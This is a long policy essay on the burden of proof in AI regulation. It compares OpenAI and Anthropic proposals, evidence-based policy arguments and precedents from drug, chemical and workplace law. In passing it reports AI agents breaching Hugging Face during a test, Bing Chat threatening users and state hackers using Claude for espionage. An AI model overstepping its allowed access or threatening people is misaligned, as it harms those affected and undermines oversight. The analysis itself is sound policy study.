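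OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they would have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

OpenAI has been less willing to let a government decide whether its evidence is good enough. Its 2026 blueprint for a federal law supports mandatory evaluation of the most capable models by CAISI, the U.S. government's AI testing centre. But Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that the centre would only recommend safeguards and could not "approve or block deployments". Nothing in that process would stop developers from releasing a model if the test results were inconclusive.

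On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass a set capability threshold. Hours earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, he wanted regulators to be able to block the training or release of models above certain thresholds if they lacked matching safeguards. Developers that failed to meet their burden could then face real consequences, which OpenAI's blueprint did not provide for.

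Some critics want to go further than a burden of proof and ban some AI outright. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded to Amodei by calling for a ban on AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Under such a ban, a developer could not get permission by producing better evidence.

Both companies' proposals apply the burden only above a threshold, so someone first has to establish that a model has reached it. OpenAI suggests relying partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Developers can measure it without running a long series of dangerous-capability tests. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's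 *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code. If developers measure their own models in ways that nobody else can check, they can avoid the burden by reporting scores that put their models below the threshold.

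## Should restrictions wait for demonstrated harm?

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. Newsom said that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had already written to him that there was little scientific evidence of such harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both as examples of a wider call for "evidence-based AI policy". Its supporters would reverse the burden that Wasil proposed, so that whoever wants a restriction has to show the danger first. How heavy that burden is depends on what these supporters accept as evidence.

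### Five things that "evidence of harm" can mean

| Rung of evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability in a test | The model can do something an attack would require | Whether it would help a real person |
| Uplift in a trial | People do better with the model than without it | Whether anyone would try, and whether defences would stop them |
| Attempted misuse | Someone is trying to do harm with the model | Whether the model helped |
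| Actual harm | Someone suffered a loss, and a model played a part | Whether the loss would have happened anyway |
| Harm that would not have happened without the model | The model made the difference | How often it will happen again |

The order is rough, because an incompetent attacker can attempt misuse with a model that provides no help. Most of the precautionary designations since 2025 rested on capability tests and expert opinion. Only Anthropic's relied much on an uplift trial.

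People who ask for evidence often don't specify which kind they want. Lofgren's letter referred to harm itself. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep their existing rules until people understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. A good uplift trial could provide much of the evidence Casado wanted, but it would not demonstrate the harm that Lofgren's letter referred to.

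### The case for waiting

People can imagine far more AI disasters than any government could guard against. If a plausible story were enough to justify a restriction, there would be no natural limit on restrictions, and each would have real drawbacks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have objected that nobody has past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from highly advanced AI. A rule that compares expected losses doesn't help much if the probabilities are made up.

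Rules written early can also lock in mistakes. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that OpenAI released o1-mini at about the time SB 1047 was vetoed. This small model almost certainly fell below the limit, but it beat many leading models at programming and mathematics. It belonged to a new type of model that improves by doing more computing on each question, and the limit counted only the computing used in training. The paper also discusses a Texas bill on uses of AI that might have required a small business to write an impact assessment if it advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

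These are good reasons to make rules easy to change, but weaker reasons to wait for harm, since California's legislators would not have learned from an attack that training compute was about to become a poor measure of ability.

The strongest argument for waiting is that harm depends on more than a model's capabilities. An attacker also needs materials, skill and a way past existing defences. For example, an email filter can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. A model may therefore do well on a dangerous-capability test and still add little danger. This argument supports measuring how much risk the model adds, which researchers can do before anyone gets hurt.

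### Measuring the added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out how to assess the marginal risk of open-weight models, which they define as the risk these models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. An analyst first identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The analyst then describes the risks and defences that exist without open models, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, and considers how easily defenders could respond. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties.

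This method led to different conclusions about two kinds of misuse, so it does not always favour developers. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models as well. They found considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because people could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, the models ran on ordinary laptops, and victims had already suffered.

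Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show added risk. This result is easy to misuse in an argument about the burden of proof, because the six incomplete studies don't show whether open models are dangerous or safe.

Kapoor and colleagues want policymakers to consider further intervention if research reduces the uncertainty and shows that the marginal risk is significant. They do not ask governments to wait for casualties. They treat trials as relevant evidence, citing two studies in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to information for biological attacks. They acknowledge that their framework can't deal with unforeseen risks or weigh risks against benefits, and they leave out scenarios in which AI takes over.

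Their conclusion about software flaws shows how quickly such an assessment can go out of date. In February 2024 they knew of no evidence that malicious users had used open models to automate the search for them, and they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. By September 2026, OpenAI's Astra had found and exploited unknown flaws in well-protected software. Astra is a closed model, so it doesn't contradict what they wrote, but their assumption would now need to be checked again before anyone relied on it.

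The result also depends on the baseline. As OpenAI argued about ChatGPT agent, comparing each model only with the last one can hide a gradual rise in risk. If each new model made an attacker 20% more likely to succeed than the model before it, the attacker would be about six times as likely to succeed after ten releases (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2). A fixed baseline, such as Anthropic's baseline of 2023 tools, avoids this problem, but it can count help that attackers could already get elsewhere as the new model's contribution. Regulators need the comparison with the last model to decide whether restricting the new one would help, and the fixed baseline to see how far the total risk has risen.

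Most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The paper adds that a comparison at release can't establish how much harm an open-weight model might do later. If a government may act only after someone has measured a model's marginal risk (the risk it adds beyond existing tools), and nobody has to measure it, the government could wait indefinitely.

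### Resilience, or rules for large developers

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues against drastic restrictions on AI. "Normal" here means that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions. It does not mean unimportant, since the paper also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In slides for the World Bank with the same title, Narayanan proposed making society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand attacks and recover from them.

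The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 essay *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* explains what makes a restriction extraordinary. One factor is that it falls on companies that make tools instead of on the people who misuse them. It is more extraordinary if a less restrictive measure, such as investment in resilience, could address the risk. On this reasoning, even proof of actual harm would not justify restricting a model unless the government also showed that better defences could not address the risk.

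This is a demanding test, but a review on the legal site Jotwell notes that the argument does not extend to laws on present harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both giving some risks low priority because they are "speculative" and delaying preparations until a risk is more immediate. The objection to delay is hard to answer, because resilience also takes time to build. A government that wants better defences against engineered viruses has to start before there is an attack, and it needs some evidence about which threats to prepare for.

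Ball and Ramakrishnan propose rules for the companies that develop the most powerful systems, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They are sometimes grouped with the sceptics because they criticise rules for particular models and for particular uses. Their own rules would spare small companies and cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as poor protection of trade secrets. They concede that these rules would miss smaller developers' models if dangerous capabilities became widespread.

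Unlike the sceptics, they think regulation should not depend on demonstrated harm, because its main value at this stage is to anticipate dangers and gather information. A law that applied only once a model had shown a dangerous property would give developers a reason not to look for such properties. They consider some transparency requirements justified now, such as regular disclosure of major new capabilities and of the tests a company has run. They take no position on stricter measures, such as nuclear-style inspections, and suspect they might disagree with each other about them.

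### Who holds the evidence?

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that a very high standard of evidence favours the risks that somebody has chosen to study and publish. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on how it happened. Researchers also find it easier to test whether a model makes an openly offensive remark than to trace its effects on a society.

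Evidence may arrive slowly, too. Scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and their prediction led people to look for it. The companies that a rule would restrict may also have the best access to evidence and reasons not to collect it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies about documents that describe dangers, because an opponent could use them in court.

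Casper and colleagues also compare current calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation. The comparison shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that they are doing so here. By the mid-1960s researchers had strong statistical evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, while in 2024 nobody had comparable evidence of mass casualties from AI. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 signatories of a 2024 article calling for evidence-based policy had industry ties that the article did not disclose. This is a fair criticism of the article and a reason to check its argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it.

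Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but draw the opposite conclusion about process regulation because it produces the missing evidence.

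They list 15 measures of this kind, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the United States had fully met only one, by having a government AI institute. They expect the measures to cost developers little, partly because the largest companies had already promised some of them. They argue that if the evidence from these measures later leads to stricter rules, it will be because that evidence persuaded people.

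The two categories can overlap. A duty to publish a risk assessment is a process rule, but it also delays the product if developers must finish the assessment before release and it requires a trial as long as the eight-week laboratory study of novices. Process rules also leave open what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. In legal terms, they put the burden of production on developers, but the government may still bear the burden of persuasion.

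### A partial agreement

The 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticised had called for risks to "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policy. In 2025 its 17 signatories and three new co-authors published a fuller statement in *Science*, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*. Rishi Bommasani, the paper's lead author, and his colleagues argued that evidence should inform policy and that policy should also help produce evidence faster. They suggested measures including encouraging tests before release, requiring more disclosure from companies, monitoring harm after release and protecting independent researchers.

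This comes close to what Casper and colleagues wanted. Both groups would have governments require or encourage companies to produce information before anyone has demonstrated harm. How much evidence a government should need before it restricts a model remains in dispute, and neither group specifies a level that would be enough. Their agreement therefore helps a regulator that has too little information, but not one that has all the test results and still can't tell whether a model is dangerous.

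### Do the events of 2025 and 2026 meet the demand?

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign with little human help. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. The campaign did actual harm, but it does not clearly meet the highest standard of evidence, which is harm that would not have happened without AI. A state's hackers could have attacked the same organisations without Claude, though perhaps more slowly.

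Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its account. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the warnings as an attempt to get open models regulated out of existence. A committee of the U.S. House of Representatives asked Dario Amodei to testify.

Later evidence made the campaign harder to dismiss as a single case, though most of it came from the same company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes similar methods spreading to criminals and lone individuals. In one case, criminals broke into a software provider and took data from roughly 200 of its customers. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking over one year. The September report tries to estimate uplift from the speed, scale and depth of attacks, but it has no comparison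 group of similar attackers without AI, and it acknowledges that this kind of crime existed before. The report is therefore good evidence that harm occurred, but weaker evidence of how much the models added to it.

The breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test in July 2026, was different because no human attacker had chosen the target. It did harm, and it is also the strongest candidate for the highest rung, since there would have been no attack without the agents. A sceptic could argue that the cause was a badly contained test, and that the breach is weak evidence about models on sale to the public. That somewhat weakens the case for restricting release, but not the case for restricting training and testing, the stages at which OpenAI itself later proposed to require safety cases. The damage was also far below the mass casualties that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

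The biological cases in Anthropic's September report are weaker evidence of harm than the headlines suggested. Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could contribute to weapons or to medicine, such as research on bird flu and on toxins. It banned the accounts, in some cases for evading its ban on use in certain countries. But it did not claim that the scientists intended harm, so the cases show possible, not proven, attempts at misuse. Anthropic said the cases were evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats".

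News reports were less precise. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* mentioned weapons in its headline, although the article included the caveat about intent. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips wrote of about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity, but Anthropic had described most of them as ordinary civilian science. The word "blocked" in both headlines also oversimplifies what happened, since the company's filters let most or all of the work through in three of the five cases. In one of those three, Claude Opus 5 helped draft a complete grant application in about an hour.

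The cases still show that researchers linked to states were willing to hide their location to use American models, and that some of them sent requests to a rival model when Claude would have refused. Because these researchers had a substitute, it is harder to establish the marginal risk of any one model. Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic's selection of cases, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published them, according to the Florida radio station WDBO.

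The U.S. government did not treat these events as a reason for binding restrictions. In June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, President Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the testing framework by early August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that they had still not published it in September. Neither the government nor the companies had to release the results. McPhillips reported that Congress had been unwilling to rein in the technology. Voluntary testing with no duty to publish the results may give officials useful information before any harm occurs, but it doesn't help outsiders settle the dispute about evidence.

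So the events largely meet the demand for evidence of actual harm from hacking, but not from biological weapons. Anyone who treats "AI harm" as a single question can conclude that harm has or has not been demonstrated by choosing the example.

### When the first proof would be the catastrophe

Waiting for demonstrated harm works best when the harms are frequent and fairly small. If a model that causes fraud would have a 50% chance of causing a case each month, ten months without a case would be strong evidence that the model doesn't cause fraud, because the chance of such a long gap would otherwise be only 0.1%. If it does cause fraud, the first cases come early and leave time to act.

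Suppose a dangerous model creates a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, while a harmless one creates none. Even if the model is dangerous, there is a 90% chance of ten years without an attack. Someone who initially thought the model equally likely to be dangerous or harmless would, after ten such years, still have reason to think there is about a 47% chance it is dangerous. Their estimate would barely have changed, and they would have no clear evidence of danger until an attack killed a million people.

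The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues argue that this record contributed to the neglect of safety warnings. Nine successes are too few to rule out a failure rate of 28% with 95% confidence, and even the whole shuttle fleet's 24 earlier flights are too few to rule out 11%.

For rare catastrophes, people therefore have to base their decisions on capability tests, uplift trials and near misses. A regulator can still screen out weak claims by asking for a described route to the harm, a positive test or trial on an important part of that route, and some sign that people would attempt it. Most imagined disasters would fail at least one of these. Help with biological weapons comes closer to meeting them, though the evidence on uplift is mixed and the evidence of intent is indirect.

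Successful precautions make the record even harder to interpret, because a sceptic can cite the absence of harm as proof that nobody needed them. In the bird flu case, Anthropic estimated that Claude had given only limited help, mostly clerical. But Anthropic's filters had confined the researcher to its weakest models, so the case provides little evidence of what a stronger model would have done without those filters.

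Even an attack might not show whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic notes that investigators would struggle to tell the deliberate release of a virus that already circulates in nature from an ordinary outbreak. They might never learn that an attack had happened, let alone whether a model had helped.

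## What do drug, chemical and environmental rules show about who must prove what?

Regulators in older fields have had to choose between waiting for harm and demanding proof of safety, often after people had died. Since 1962, American drug makers have had to persuade a regulator before they can sell a new drug. Under the American chemicals law of 1976, the regulator had to justify any ban, and failed even for asbestos after ten years of work. Advocates of AI licensing usually cite drug regulation, but a general-purpose model differs from a drug in ways that affect what anyone can prove about it.

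### Drugs before and after 1962

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep infections, after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, recounts that the liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and that more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress passed a law that required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

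The default still favoured the company. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not act within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug, as the FDA notes in an account of the period. Officials could block a drug or delay it by demanding more data, according to another FDA history. So the company had to produce evidence, but officials had to find that evidence inadequate before the deadline to keep the drug off the market.

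The next change followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. It never reached the American market, because its FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the company for more data. *Part III* of the FDA's official history calls this a disaster narrowly averted. About 20,000 American patients had still taken the drug in an unregulated trial, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, and the FDA identified 17 cases of birth defects linked to it in the United States.

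Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962. Since then a company has needed the FDA's approval before selling a new drug, whereas before it could go ahead if the FDA didn't object in time. The amendments gave the FDA 180 days to decide instead of 60. They also required companies to show that a drug works, with "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies. The FDA long expected two such trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing each trial, its chance of passing both is about 1 in 1,600.

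Thalidomide supports these changes less than people often assume. The FDA kept it off the market under the old law, though only because one reviewer was stubborn. Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have exposed the danger, since thalidomide worked well as a sedative. Most of the Americans it harmed got it in trials, before any decision about sale, so the stricter rules for trials were the most relevant reforms. AI models can also cause harm before their developers decide whether to release them, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

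### Asbestos and the American chemicals law

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), each of the roughly 62,000 industrial chemicals already in use could stay on the market unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) showed that it posed an unreasonable risk. A company with a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before making it. If the agency did nothing, the company could go ahead, a default that Congress had ended for new drugs in 1962.

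The EPA also needed some evidence before it could order a company to test a chemical. It had to find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that people were exposed to large amounts of it. Courts set this standard fairly low. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency*, the judges required a "more-than-theoretical" basis for thinking that exposure would be dangerous. In another case, summarised by the Environmental Law Reporter (1988), a court held that the EPA didn't have to show that people were exposed at seriously harmful levels. But the agency still had to write a rule for each chemical and defend it. Most chemicals in use have never been tested for safety, according to the legal scholar Rothschild (2024).

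Asbestos should have been easy to regulate. The EPA began work on it in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies, and concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives over 13 years, or 148 with future benefits discounted, and would cost $450 million to $800 million.

Two years later, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the ban. The court accepted that asbestos was dangerous. Its main objection was that TSCA required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. The law listed measures from warning labels to a total ban, and the court held that the agency had to start with the lightest and work upwards, calculating the costs and benefits of each. The EPA had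 compared only two scenarios, one with no new rules and one with no asbestos.

The court also reviewed the ban product by product. The EPA's figures imply an overall cost of roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved, but costs varied widely by product. Banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. Banning brakes and similar parts accounted for nearly three-quarters of the ban's benefit, and the judges were tempted to side with the agency on that part. They refused because they gave deaths caused by substitutes the same weight as deaths caused by asbestos, and the EPA had not studied whether cars designed for asbestos brakes would crash more often with substitutes. It had also declined to assess substitutes that were themselves known to cause cancer.

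This was a fair point about substitutes, and similar to Sunstein's objection that precautions create risks of their own. The "least burdensome" rule did more damage. The EPA lost because it had to prove too many things, including that every lighter measure would fail. The standard of proof was not especially high, since the court described "substantial evidence" as less than the weight of the evidence. The Knight Institute's reasoning about extraordinary restrictions implies a similar task for an AI regulator, which could restrict a model only after showing that better defences could not address the risk.

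Rothschild writes that the law was long considered ineffective, and that after the ruling the EPA stopped trying to ban chemicals under it. Congress amended the law in 2016. The EPA no longer has to choose the least burdensome measure, and it considers costs only when choosing a remedy, not when judging whether a risk is unreasonable. It can also order tests more easily and has deadlines for reviewing old chemicals. In March 2024, 35 years after it first tried to ban asbestos, the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type that companies still imported.

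The EPA still has to show that a chemical already in use poses an unreasonable risk. But under the 2016 law, inconclusive evidence on a new chemical now counts against the company. The company must wait for the agency's decision, and the EPA has to restrict the chemical if there is too little information to judge it.

### "No data, no market"

The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, instead puts the burden of proof on companies. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its hazards. The article containing this duty is titled "No data, no market". More data are required at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year.

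Registration under REACH gives companies the burden of production but leaves the burden of persuasion open. The agency checks that each registration is complete but examines only some closely, so a company can sell a registered substance even though no official has concluded that it is safe. People sometimes describe REACH as making companies prove that their chemicals are safe, but registration doesn't require this.

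Under two other parts of REACH, companies bear the burden of persuasion only after officials have found a serious hazard. Officials can put a substance of very high concern, such as one that causes cancer, on a list that makes its use illegal without permission. A company that wants permission must then show that it adequately controls the risk or, failing that, that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Officials can also restrict a substance that is not on the list, but they must show that it poses an unacceptable risk.

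This arrangement could suit AI. Every developer of a powerful model would supply test results, and only those whose models reached an alert threshold would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate. The arrangement would be less useful if developers ran weak tests, because they could submit all the required results even if the data were poor.

### Benzene and the precautionary principle

A regulator can also shift the burden of proof by adopting a presumption, but a court may shift it back. In 1978 the U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace air limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA's policy was to assume that a carcinogen had no safe level unless someone proved otherwise, and then to set the lowest limit that industry could achieve.

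The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the limit in 1980. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, held that OSHA first had to show that existing exposure more likely than not posed a significant risk. For example, he wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from chlorinated drinking water would clearly not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol fumes might well be. He left OSHA to draw the line between them and allowed it to use cautious assumptions when interpreting its data. Justice Marshall objected in dissent that this would stop OSHA from acting when science could not yet measure a risk.

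In 1987, OSHA set the same limit of 1 part per million, this time with calculations of the risk. The ruling therefore improved the evidence but delayed the protection by nine years. The Fifth Circuit later cited the ruling when it held that the EPA had to justify its asbestos ban.

The precautionary principle in EU law is more favourable to regulators, though it doesn't simply reverse the burden of proof. The EU's founding treaties require environmental policy to follow the principle but don't define it. A European Commission statement from 2000 says that restrictions based on the principle should be proportionate, take account of costs and benefits, and change as new evidence arrives. It also says that officials can require a company to supply the evidence, but that they should decide this case by case.

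When the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to speed their growth, the manufacturer, Pfizer, sued. The EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk that resistant bacteria would spread to people. In 2002 the EU's lower court upheld the ban anyway. It ruled that officials need not wait until a risk is fully proven, but that they must first assess the science and can't act on a purely hypothetical risk. In effect, the precautionary principle leaves the burden of proof on regulators but lowers the standard they must meet.

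International trade rules set a further limit. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the EU was delaying approval of genetically modified crops. A WTO panel found in 2006 that the EU had in practice stopped approving them between June 1999 and August 2003, causing undue delay. It also ruled against nine bans by individual member states. WTO rules allow provisional restrictions when scientific evidence is too limited to assess a risk, if the government seeks more evidence and reviews the restriction within a reasonable time. The panel held that this exception did not apply because the EU's own scientists had been able to assess the crops.

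That distinction matters for precautionary designations because a developer might lack the evidence to assess a model at all, or might have assessed it thoroughly and found that it falls in the middle zone. The WTO exception is designed for the first situation. The panel did not rule on whether the crops were safe, so the case doesn't show that the European restrictions were false alarms.

### The burdens compared

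| Rule | If nobody acts | Who supplies evidence | Who loses if it is inconclusive | What they must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1938 | Sale allowed after 60 days | Company | Company, if officials object in time | Safety |
| US drugs, since 1962 | No sale | Company | Company | Safety, and substantial evidence that the drug works |
| US chemicals already in use, 1976 | Sale allowed | Mainly the EPA | EPA | Unreasonable risk, and that no lighter measure would do |
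| US new chemicals, since 2016 | No production | Company; the EPA can order tests | Company | That the chemical is unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk |
| REACH registration | No sale | Company | Not decided at this stage | Only that the data are complete |
| REACH, listed substances | No use | Company | Company | Adequate control, or benefits above risks and no alternative |
| US workplace limits, after the benzene case | Existing exposure allowed | OSHA | OSHA | That a significant risk is more likely than not |

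### Did stricter drug approval cost lives?

The economist Sam Peltzman reported in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year had fallen by more than half after 1962. He argued that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. That same year, the pharmacologist William Wardell found that many drugs had reached patients in Britain before patients in the United States, a delay that became known as the "drug lag".

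Neither finding isolates the effect of the law. Thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious everywhere, and researchers may have used up the easier discoveries. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas found that research productivity had also fallen in Britain, but less than in the United States. This suggests that the 1962 law caused part of the US decline.

There is also good evidence that the old system let useless drugs through. The 1962 law required the FDA to review drugs it had cleared since 1938 without proof that they worked. By 1984 it had reviewed about 3,400 products and judged roughly 1,050 ineffective. These were false negatives in a loose sense, because patients had paid for treatments that did nothing and perhaps gone without ones that worked.

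Evidence from a later change is more favourable to faster approval. From 1992, companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide sooner. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA later withdrew as unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. The FDA had not lowered its formal standard of proof, so this supports giving regulators more staff, but not necessarily asking companies for less evidence.

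The choice of cases affects all such studies. Researchers can count patients who waited for a good drug that another country approved earlier, but they usually can't count people whom a regulator saved from a bad drug, because those people never took it. A 1960 study of drugs available in Britain but not in the United States would have counted thalidomide as a harmful delay. The studies are also biased in the other direction, since nobody can list the good drugs that companies never developed because approval had become too expensive.

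### Four false alarms among 88

The European Environment Agency's first report on ignored warnings, in 2001, contained 14 case studies of dangers such as asbestos. The agency had also looked for precautions that proved unnecessary but found no examples strong enough to include, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. Its second report, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), was partly meant to fill what the agency called an acknowledged gap.

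In that report's chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms. They concluded that four were false alarms: a blight of American maize, the feared swine flu epidemic of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, and irradiated food. In most of the others, they found that the risk was real, scientists had not settled the question, or no regulator had acted.

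The count of four in 88 is correctly reported, but it is the share of critics' complaints upheld in the chapter (4.5%), and the conclusions people draw from it go too far. PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk, summarises the report as showing that precaution is "nearly always beneficial". The Nature Institute quotes the chapter's view that fear of false positives is misplaced. To find how often precautions are mistaken, someone would have to start from a list of precautionary restrictions, including those nobody complained about, and establish how dangerous each product was.

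A critic writing for the Cambridge Network objects to the definition of a false positive as well. A case counted only if regulators had acted and there was high confidence that the risk was low, which excludes every case still in doubt. If 20 of the other 84 cases turned out to be harmless products that regulators had restricted, the share of false positives would rise from 4.5% to 27%. Some cases may never be resolved, because scientists have less reason to study a product after a ban. The critic also attacks the agency's links with environmental groups, which is a much weaker argument.

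A restriction can also be a mistake when the danger is real. Asbestos pipe did cause cancer, so banning it would not have been a false alarm by this definition. But few people would spend $43 million or more per life saved if the same money could save more lives elsewhere.

The same problem arises when counting false positives among AI models. Under the agency's definition, few or none of the precautionary designations of 2025 and 2026 would count as false positives, because hardly anyone has shown with high confidence that a designated model was below its threshold.

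### Is an AI model like a drug?

An FDA for AI had supporters inside and outside the U.S. government in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes Kevin Hassett, President Trump's economic adviser, as wanting models released after they have been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said drug makers do about $1 billion worth of work to convince the FDA, and that a similar process was the least people should have for AI.

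In a later interview, quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, Hinton asked for "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm. He compared the technology companies' position to releasing thalidomide and suing afterwards. His standard is close to the FDA's, which lets a cancer drug have severe side effects if it helps enough. But a drug's benefits and harms mostly affect the same patient, who can decide whether to take it, while the victims of a weapon made with a model's help never agreed to the risk. This difference favours using workplace and chemical rules as the model for AI, because they protect people from risks that others create.

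The FDA also approves a drug for particular conditions, so the company knows which patients to study and what to compare the drug with. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and no trial could cover them all. In this respect it is more like asbestos, which went into brakes, pipes and roofing, with different risks and benefits in each. This favours requiring companies to supply data and restricting specific uses, as REACH does. A rule like the FDA's would work better for a single capability that regulators can define narrowly, such as helping novices to grow a virus.

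Dangerous AI capabilities are also harder to measure than the effects of drugs. Drug trials can count deaths or measure tumours, but researchers testing whether a model helps with biological weapons can't let anyone finish the task. Even the results of the eight-week laboratory study of novices were consistent with both no benefit and a doubling of success. Requiring FDA-style evidence could therefore amount to a ban on capable models. A regulator could instead ask for a cautious estimate based on several kinds of evidence, like the one OSHA produced when it set the benzene limit again.

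Drug trials don't prove safety beyond doubt either. If 3,000 patients take a drug without a certain side effect, the rule of three excludes only rates above about 1 in 1,000. The FDA accepts this partly because it can monitor a drug after approval and withdraw it if it harms patients. When the FDA found out about the poisonous sulfanilamide, it sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists and retrieved the 234 gallons that remained. Nobody can retrieve an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it, which is the strongest reason to require approval before such models are released.

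Theft creates the same problem before release. *Certified Safe* points out that having a model's weights is almost the same as having trained the model. It therefore proposes requiring developers to get permission, including approval of their security, before training starts. Drug law has no close equivalent, since a thief who stole one batch of a drug could not make unlimited copies of it.

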